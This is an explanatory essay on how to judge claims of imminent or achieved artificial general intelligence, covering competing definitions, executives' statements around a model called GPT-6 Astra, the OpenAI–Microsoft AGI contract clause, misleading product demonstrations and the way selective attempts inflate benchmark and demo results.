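# From AI Demonstrations to Deployed Value: Judging Claims of Imminent General Intelligence

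## The argument from a demonstration to economic transformation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter, which does one thing. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists from 2001. For years, only a small group at the edge of the field used it. The prospect of AGI now influences investment and worries governments. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* recounts how the term's meaning has shifted over that time.

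Executives and researchers often draw conclusions about the economy from AI demonstrations. After a system solves an old mathematics problem or builds a working program in a few minutes, someone concludes that AGI is near or already here, and listeners take this to mean that work and growth will soon be very different. This argument has several parts, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

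### From the stage to a million customers

A demonstration shows what a system can do under conditions the presenter chooses. It can be a live event, a video, a benchmark score or a finished result such as a proof. A deployed service is a product that customers use for real work, and someone bears its costs and the consequences of its failures. Deployed value is what the service adds, which can be measured by revenue, finished output, profit or productivity.

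Suppose a company demonstrates an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) on stage by asking it to book a weekend in Lisbon. The agent finds a flight, picks a hotel and pays, and the confirmation appears ninety seconds later. The presenter chose the city, dates and websites, and could have changed them if the rehearsal had gone badly.

Now the company sells the agent as a travel service to a million customers. Some want to bring a dog, need a wheelchair at the gate, or have a credit card and passport in different names. Fares expire between the search and the payment. When a family arrives at a hotel that has no room for them, somebody has to take their call and cover the cost. An agent that gets 99 in 100 bookings right will look flawless in almost any demonstration, but over a million bookings it will get 10,000 wrong.

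Even an agent that gets most bookings right may not add value. If, to use invented figures, the company charges $10 a booking and each mistake costs $400 to repair, a million bookings at 99% accuracy bring in $10 million and require $4 million in repairs, before computing and staff costs. At 97%, repairs cost $12 million and the company loses money, though the demonstration's audience could hardly have told the two agents apart. The customer may not benefit either. If she used to book her own trips in twenty minutes and now spends twenty minutes checking the agent's work, she has paid $10 and saved no time.

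### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI ties it to work. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that merely helps a worker. "Most economically valuable work" is vaguer because it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many of them make "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

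Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for AGI. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he defined it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He included even the rarest, such as coming up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. Solving a problem that somebody else has posed would not be enough. He also included physical intelligence, such as athletes' control of their bodies. Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual humans have done these things, and he reserved "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do. By this standard, he thought the systems of January 2026 were "nowhere near" AGI and that it was five to ten years away.

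Researchers at his own company had earlier proposed a scale with no single finishing line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", grade a system on two things: how well it performs, and over how wide a range of tasks. The performance grades above "no AI" are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill
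- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

A narrow system can reach the top of this scale. The chess program Stockfish is rated superhuman, though it can only play chess. A general system must perform at a given grade across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match to most earlier definitions, and they place OpenAI's threshold two grades higher, at Exceptional. They did not specify the tasks that would determine a system's grade. A later Google paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to address this with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

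*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. These are drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from new experience. The total can hide such gaps, so the individual scores are more informative. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia.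 They chose to weight the abilities equally and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

These definitions differ in more than strictness, so people could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it was AGI. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the GPT-4 generation were already AGI, because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them for. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues graded much the same models as Emerging, since they were competent at short essays and simple code but below that level at most other tasks. GPT-4 scored about a quarter of the points on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Hassabis's definition easily excludes it.

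*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison but tests a claim instead of a model. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under a definition that looks only at task performance. It failed under the levels, under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and under a definition that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition because evidence that the systems replace labour was lacking. The comparison illustrates the problem more than it measures it, because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025.

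The problem remains with newer models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defined as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which the computer is only part of the work. A model could meet it and still not meet Hassabis's because it lacks a body.

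### What counts as transformation

"Transformation" is at least as loose a word, but economists have measures for it, including growth. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, meant a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Going from 3% growth a year to 30% would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. Sarma and colleagues date the start of societal transformation much earlier, to when AI measurably affects things like productivity or labour markets at a significant scale. An economy could reach that point without ever coming near 30% growth.

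Employment is another measure. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for the extreme case, in which AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses its economic use. They distinguish this from AGI.

One can also measure the share of tasks that AI has taken over, though the result depends on whether one counts kinds of task, hours or wages. Employment does not have to fall as this share rises. If AI did 30% of the tasks in every office job, staff might spend the freed time on the other 70%, and firms might even hire more people because the work had become cheaper.

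The choice of measure can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The corresponding year for the full automation of labour was 2116. The reason for the 69-year gap is not obvious. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date in one place to the deployment that full automation would require, and in another they attribute the gap to how the question was framed.

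### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning from the stage to the economy looks like this:

1. The system really did what the audience saw, under the conditions that the presenter described.
2. A system that can do this has general ability, enough to count as AGI under a stated definition.
3. A system with that ability will be reliable in ordinary use: it will succeed consistently and predictably, and do limited harm when it fails.
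4. A company can turn a system that reliable into a service that customers will pay for, at a price that covers its costs.
5. Services of this kind will spread far enough to change growth, employment or the share of tasks that AI performs, by a stated amount and before a stated date.

Conclusion: the economy will change by that amount before that date.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion, but each premise can fail on its own. In the case of the booking agent, an employee may have secretly typed in the payment details. The agent may have worked without help but be able to handle only three travel websites. It may be good at every kind of office errand but still get one in thirty wrong. It may rarely make mistakes but cost more per trip than travellers will pay, or the airlines may block it. Or it may become a profitable and popular product without raising the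 economy's growth rate.

Doubts about individual premises add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole chain about 33%. That is the chance of reaching economic transformation by this route, and there are others. Narrow technologies can earn a great deal without satisfying premise 2. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which brings in billions without being intelligent. A failed premise therefore weakens the demonstration as evidence of coming economic change, but doesn't show that the economy will stay as it is.

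In public discussion, audiences often take a claim about step two as a claim about step five, partly because definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues made "potential, not deployment" one of their principles. They count a system that can do the tasks as an AGI even if nobody ever uses it, because law, ethics or social resistance may keep a capable system out of use. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. But a listener who has OpenAI's charter in mind associates "AGI" with most economically valuable work, which already sounds like steps three to five. When the speaker gives no definition, the listener has to supply one. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave no definition when they spoke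 of AGI in September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra.

Specialists talk past each other in the same way. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when wider change begins. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast the first, while economists forecast the last. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

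Premises 3 to 5 are about the future, and base rates are one source of evidence for or against them. A base rate is how often, or how soon, something happened in comparable past cases. If twenty companies had shown booking agents on stage and six had paying customers within three years, the base rate for a paid service within three years would be 30%.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable. The forecaster could group the booking agent with other travel websites, other AI products or other machines promoted as able to act without supervision, and each choice may give a different base rate.

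## Claims that general intelligence is near or has arrived

Some AI developers say that AGI already exists. Others say they know how to build it, or that it will arrive by a certain year. These claims require different evidence, and most lack the definition of AGI needed to check them.

### Claims that AGI already exists

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who closed a press briefing with those words on 3 September 2026. That day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates browsers, spreadsheets and other ordinary software much as a person does.

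Brockman had been more careful earlier in the briefing. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim either. His plainest statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society traces it to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, while Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) places it at the briefing.

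Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported that Brockman said, as evidence, that AI models were now "solving unsolved 100-year-old math problems" and that people could also use them in their own lives and to speed up the economy. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra filled out a tax return, designed a circuit board and built a 3D city inside a game-design program, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. It also finished a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that OpenAI said would take a person five hours.

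None of this tests Astra against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns most economically valuable work. The OpenAI test that most resembles that definition is GDPval, published in September 2025, which consists of tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the launch announcement or the system card, which describes the model's testing and safety, so the claim lacked support from that test. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and even a high score would cover single tasks rather than whole jobs.

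Brockman did make one prediction. If people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, he said, "I think it's going to be about this time", and perhaps about this model. This is a forecast of how people will use a word. It could come true because OpenAI's usage catches on, or fail because usage shifts, without anyone learning more about what Astra could do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, replied with a claim that is easier to prove wrong. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. An afternoon of testing could settle that, once Walsh had said what he counts as trivial.

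Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, three days after Brockman's claim. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduced the post in full. Huang cited the pace of progress as evidence, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" (o1 is an earlier OpenAI model), but did not define AGI. His only statement about the future was that 400,000 more graphics processors, the chips that Nvidia sells for AI, were about to come online. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had already dated the achievement of AGI to March 2026, which, if right, means that Astra can't have brought it about.

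Claims later in the year were larger and no better defined. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Elon Musk announced on X on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, without naming the model he meant, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that fully self-driving cars still had not arrived. Brockman and Huang do not seem to have publicly retracted their claims by early December.

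### Claims to know the route

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company knew how to build AGI. He also expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, CryptoSlate's *Sam Altman claims OpenAI knows how to build AGI* reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar claim in April 2026 about text models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that there had been a debate about how far these models could go and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI".

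Outsiders can do little to test a claim of this kind, because the evidence is inside the company and the only conclusive proof would be to achieve general intelligence. Altman's prediction about agents was more useful because it named a year, but "join the workforce" is vague. A generous reader would accept one firm giving one agent a regular task, while a strict reader might wait for an effect on employment.

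Altman has since criticized the term AGI itself. According to Tech Trenches, he told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". A few days before the Astra launch, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He didn't withdraw his January 2025 claim to know how to build AGI, but that claim has little content if nobody can say what AGI is.

### Claims with a date

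Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He described it in unusual detail, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Someone could check a given system against much of that description. The date is harder to test because Amodei said only that powerful AI *could* come by 2026, so he would not have been wrong if 2026 ended without it.

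Hassabis's range of five to ten years from January 2026 is easier to prove wrong. It would be wrong if a system met his strict definition in 2028, or if none had done so by 2037.

Altman again attached a date to his predictions on 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported. He gave a firm date but didn't specify what AI would be able to do by then. That omission matters because smarter models are not always more useful. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship at the time, had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".

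### Why insiders deserve a hearing

People at the leading companies work with systems that outsiders cannot test. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, so anyone judging the state of AI by the products on sale that week would have underestimated it.

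Insiders also know about models before they are released. In April, Brockman told Big Technology that he had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", and Astra followed in September. OpenAI's own tests support his prediction, but Astra scored the same as its predecessor on an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

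Several of them have also called for restraint, including regulation, that would cost their companies money, which suggests that selling more AI is not their companies' only aim. In the second of his two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain and described steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" where it lacks confidence in safety.

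Outside experts now expect general intelligence sooner than they did. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines better than people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. So large a shift in one year suggests that researchers had not expected such fast progress. It is only weak support for the insiders' own dates, most of which are far earlier than 2047.

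### Why their claims deserve a discount

Nearly everyone who makes these claims gains when people believe them. By October 2025, OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Microsoft (2025). To pay for them, it needs investors and customers who expect a great deal from AI. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, and in the same month one of its researchers announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Huang mentioned an Nvidia product in the same short post as "AGI has arrived".

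Recruitment is a subtler incentive to claim that AGI is near. Brockman told Stratechery that he took AI seriously in the early 2010s partly because his smartest friends from college were working on it, which he called "a very strong signal". A company that seems close to AGI sends the same signal to the next generation of researchers. Seeming close to AGI also helps a company keep its staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, 700 employees threatened to resign. Altman has attributed their support to a shared mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), and that mission is to build AGI for everyone's benefit.

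Rivalry can also encourage claims that AGI is near. In the same interview, with the podcaster Raj Shamani, Altman discussed why so many of OpenAI's founders and executives had left to start competing companies. He said the stakes are so high that people come to trust only themselves to build this technology. In his account, each thinks the others' approach is bad and so cannot let them accumulate power. That reasoning is much more compelling to someone who believes AGI is close, so the founder of a new laboratory has a motive to hold that belief and spread it, without necessarily being dishonest.

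The claims are also vague. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age what "generally smarter than humans" could mean: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions and with what tools. A speaker who leaves those questions open can dismiss any failure a critic finds as outside what they meant. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which is close to what Altman himself had said that week.

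### When the incentive and the statement part ways

Insiders sometimes speak or act against their financial interests, so money can't explain everything they say. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November, which limited the loss, but delaying a flagship product is still expensive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, is clearly sincere, since he later pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi reported.

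The calls for a slowdown are harder to interpret. A pause that binds the whole industry hurts a leading company less than a pause it takes alone, and may protect its lead. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also serves as advertising for it. The steps Anthropic took without waiting for its rivals are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its proposals for laws that would bind every company.

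A sincere warning about an AI system can be justified even if the system lacks general ability. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them largely by itself. That is a good reason to slow down, whether or not Astra is good at other work, such as accountancy. Such warnings show that insiders believe their systems are powerful, but not that the systems have general ability, let alone that the economy will change by a given date.

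Altman held no shares in OpenAI when he wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. He therefore wasn't trying to raise the value of his own stake, though as head of the company he could still have had other motives. He now calls the arrangement a mistake because people found it so confusing that a founder had no stake.

The ARC Prize Foundation had an incentive to declare that its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, had detected AGI, because the claim would have drawn worldwide press coverage to the benchmark. Astra came close to a perfect score in its most favourable test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Ben Goertzel, who spent decades promoting the idea of AGI, was also restrained. He told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself,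 though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel has his own AI projects, so he isn't neutral about OpenAI, but he had more reason than most to want AGI to have arrived.

### The contract that depended on the word

For several years, the definition of AGI also mattered commercially. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI existed. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) pieced together how the terms changed. Details of the last two versions come from announcements by Microsoft in October 2025 and by OpenAI (2026).

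| Date | What established that AGI existed | What followed for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's definition | Its licence covered only "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn the early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion in total | It would lose its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, which an independent expert panel had to verify | It would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive position and its rights to confidential research methods, but keep its rights to models and products through 2032 |
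| April 2026 | Nothing | Its share of revenue runs to 2030, up to a cap, and its licence to 2032, whatever OpenAI achieves |

The $100 billion test comes from documents that The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024. The test had little to do with intelligence, since a company could have passed it with a dull but very profitable product, even if a system that cured diseases free of charge would have failed. The expert panel was a better idea in principle because it gave the decision to people outside the company. But the October 2025 announcement named no members and gave no criteria, and OpenAI seems never to have submitted a declaration.

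As late as 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On 27 April, they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Tech Trenches credits the quote to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

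This history is a useful test of the incentive argument. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had a direct financial reason to declare AGI, because a verified declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft, but it did not make one. Its president welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the payments stopped depending on such a declaration. Tech Trenches sees this as a shift from a testable claim to an untestable mood. A more charitable reading is that executives kept quiet while they had the contract to worry about, then said what they had believed for some time.

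On either reading, the prospect of financial gain was not enough to produce a claim while outside experts would have had to verify it. Brockman may be right about Astra, but he made his claim when it no longer had to pass the kind of check his own company had agreed to a year earlier.

### Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed

In the absence of an expert panel, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared the public evidence about Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The comparison, made on 10 September 2026, went back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The society started from the premise that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

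The proposed tests differ widely. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test, the closest to OpenAI's charter, measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The comparison also covers video games, robotics, scientific discovery and driving.

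There is little evidence about Astra itself for most of that range. An outside body tested it on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI has published scores in mathematics, computer use, software engineering and professional work. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested, so the comparison can't show that it falls short, but it does show that the claim "AGI has arrived" went well beyond what anyone had measured.

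The AGI Society also pointed out a problem with using the mathematics as evidence. OpenAI's internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which other mathematicians had yet to confirm, and Astra only formalized and checked it. Similarly, Brockman's claim was about "this model", but his evidence at the briefing was about what "these models" could do. A company with one system that proves theorems and another that books tennis courts does not necessarily have a single system that can do both.

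### Turning a claim into a forecast

A listener who wants to know whether a claim about AGI could ever turn out wrong can put these questions to the speaker:

- Which system do you mean, in which version, and with what harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts)? Can customers use it, or only your staff?
- What definition of AGI are you using, and which tasks does it cover?
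- Which people are you comparing the system with, and do they get the same tools and the same time?
- Who will judge the result, and do they gain from the answer?
- What would we have to see, and by what date, for you to say that you were wrong?
- How likely do you think it is, as a percentage?

Altman's remark that expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027 specifies only a date. A more complete prediction, with invented figures, could be that there is a 70% chance that an AI system on general sale will complete at least half of 500 paid office projects without human help by 31 December 2027. A body with no stake in any AI company would draw the projects at random from work that firms had recently bought from freelancers, and experienced buyers who didn't know who did the work would decide whether to accept it.

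One such forecast would prove little about the forecaster, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Ten such forecasts on separate questions would begin to show whether the forecaster's 70% estimates are reliable.

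## What a demonstration establishes about the system shown

A single honest success satisfies the first premise of the five-step argument because it shows that the system can succeed. If the agent on stage books a real weekend in Lisbon without help, anyone who thought that no program could do so was wrong. But a customer needs to know how often the agent succeeds, and one success is little evidence of that unless she also knows how many times the presenter tried.

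### How many attempts lie behind a success

Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the presenter records 20 attempts and shows the best one. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the presenter has about an 88% chance of having at least one success to show. In general, a system with success rate p produces at least one success in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

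| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is nine times as likely to succeed in a single live attempt as one that succeeds 10% of the time, so a success is good evidence that the audience is watching the better agent. If the presenter had 20 attempts and showed only the best, the better agent is almost certain to produce a success, but the worse one also does so 88% of the time, so a video of a success is almost useless for telling them apart.

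The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't always. An agent that can't read a particular airline's website will fail there however often the presenter tries. The presenter can get the same effect as repeated takes, though, by trying different tasks. If an agent always succeeds at 10% of trips and always fails at the rest, 20 attempts at one randomly chosen trip have only a 10% chance of producing a success, while one attempt at each of 20 random trips has an 88% chance of producing at least one.

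The presenter also has to recognize a success, which is easy for a hotel booking but hard for a legal brief that may cite an invented case. If a program can check the results and discard the failures, even a very low success rate may be enough for a demonstration. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000.

### Five demonstrations that misled

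A demonstration can mislead through editing as well as through unreported attempts. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw, with almost no delay. Google had actually given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. When the person in the video plays rock, paper, scissors, the model seems to recognize the game unaided, but the prompt Google published in a blog post contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that it was a game. In the notes under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. The model did produce the answers, but the editing hid how much easier its task was than the one the video appeared to show.

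Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 involved staging. It opened with a caption about the man in the driver's seat: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." In a 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, testified that Tesla had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get at the time.

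At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that employees were controlling many of these interactions remotely. A demonstration with a remotely operated robot can still show that its hands and joints work, but it is no evidence that software can do the bartender's job, which many viewers thought it was doing.

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of it completing a job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, looked up the job. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition model on a rented cloud computer. Devin instead ran the model and wrote a report, and some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written. Brown did the job the client had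 posted in a little over half an hour. Devin did real work in the video, but the task was different from the one described.

In the last case, OpenAI staff misdescribed a result. In October 2025, they announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate* that the model had searched the web and found solutions that other people had already published. Part of the confusion came from the word "open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher involved, deleted his post and later explained that he was excited about how such tools help researchers find and connect existing knowledge.

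Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and an original result came only seven months after the exaggerated claim, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

These five cases were chosen because they misled, so they can't show how common misleading demonstrations are. They do suggest that misleading demonstrations are exposed sooner when outsiders can check them against public material. Mathematicians could look up the Erdős solutions and objected within hours. Because Google had published the real prompts and Brown could read the Upwork advertisement, the Gemini video was exposed within days and the Devin video within weeks. Tesla had published nothing comparable about its practice runs, and Elluswamy testified only almost six years later, in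 a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much test conditions can matter even when an outside body runs the test. The benchmark's puzzle games come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it solves and how many actions it takes compared with people.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which adds features OpenAI designed for managing context (the record of earlier steps that the model can take into account). According to Live Science, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter.

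Both scores are genuine. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because the surrounding software is the same. The higher one shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it, which may matter more to a customer, provided the product she buys includes the same features. More than a third of the top score depends on the adapter, so it is a mistake to credit the model alone with 99.9%. Neither score establishes whether success at such puzzles shows general ability.

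OpenAI also changed some of its figures around the launch. An advance draft sent to news organizations gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the final announcement gave 99.9%, which shrank the gap to a perfect score from 1.4 points to 0.1. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model presents false information as fact, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating an evaluation with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets to find the highest score.

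If they are right, the selection effect applies to test runs as well as video takes. The public record doesn't show how many runs OpenAI made, and correcting an ordinary error could also have changed the figure. The choice of test affects the result much more than these revisions do. Artificial Analysis, using its own questions, put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%.

### What the checkers verified in the Riemann proof

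The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much better documented than any of the demonstrations above, at least in its result. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found the proof with Claude.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on a single line. If this is true, mathematicians can say very precisely how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

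Alpöge posted a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of whether it came from a person, an AI or a lucky guess.

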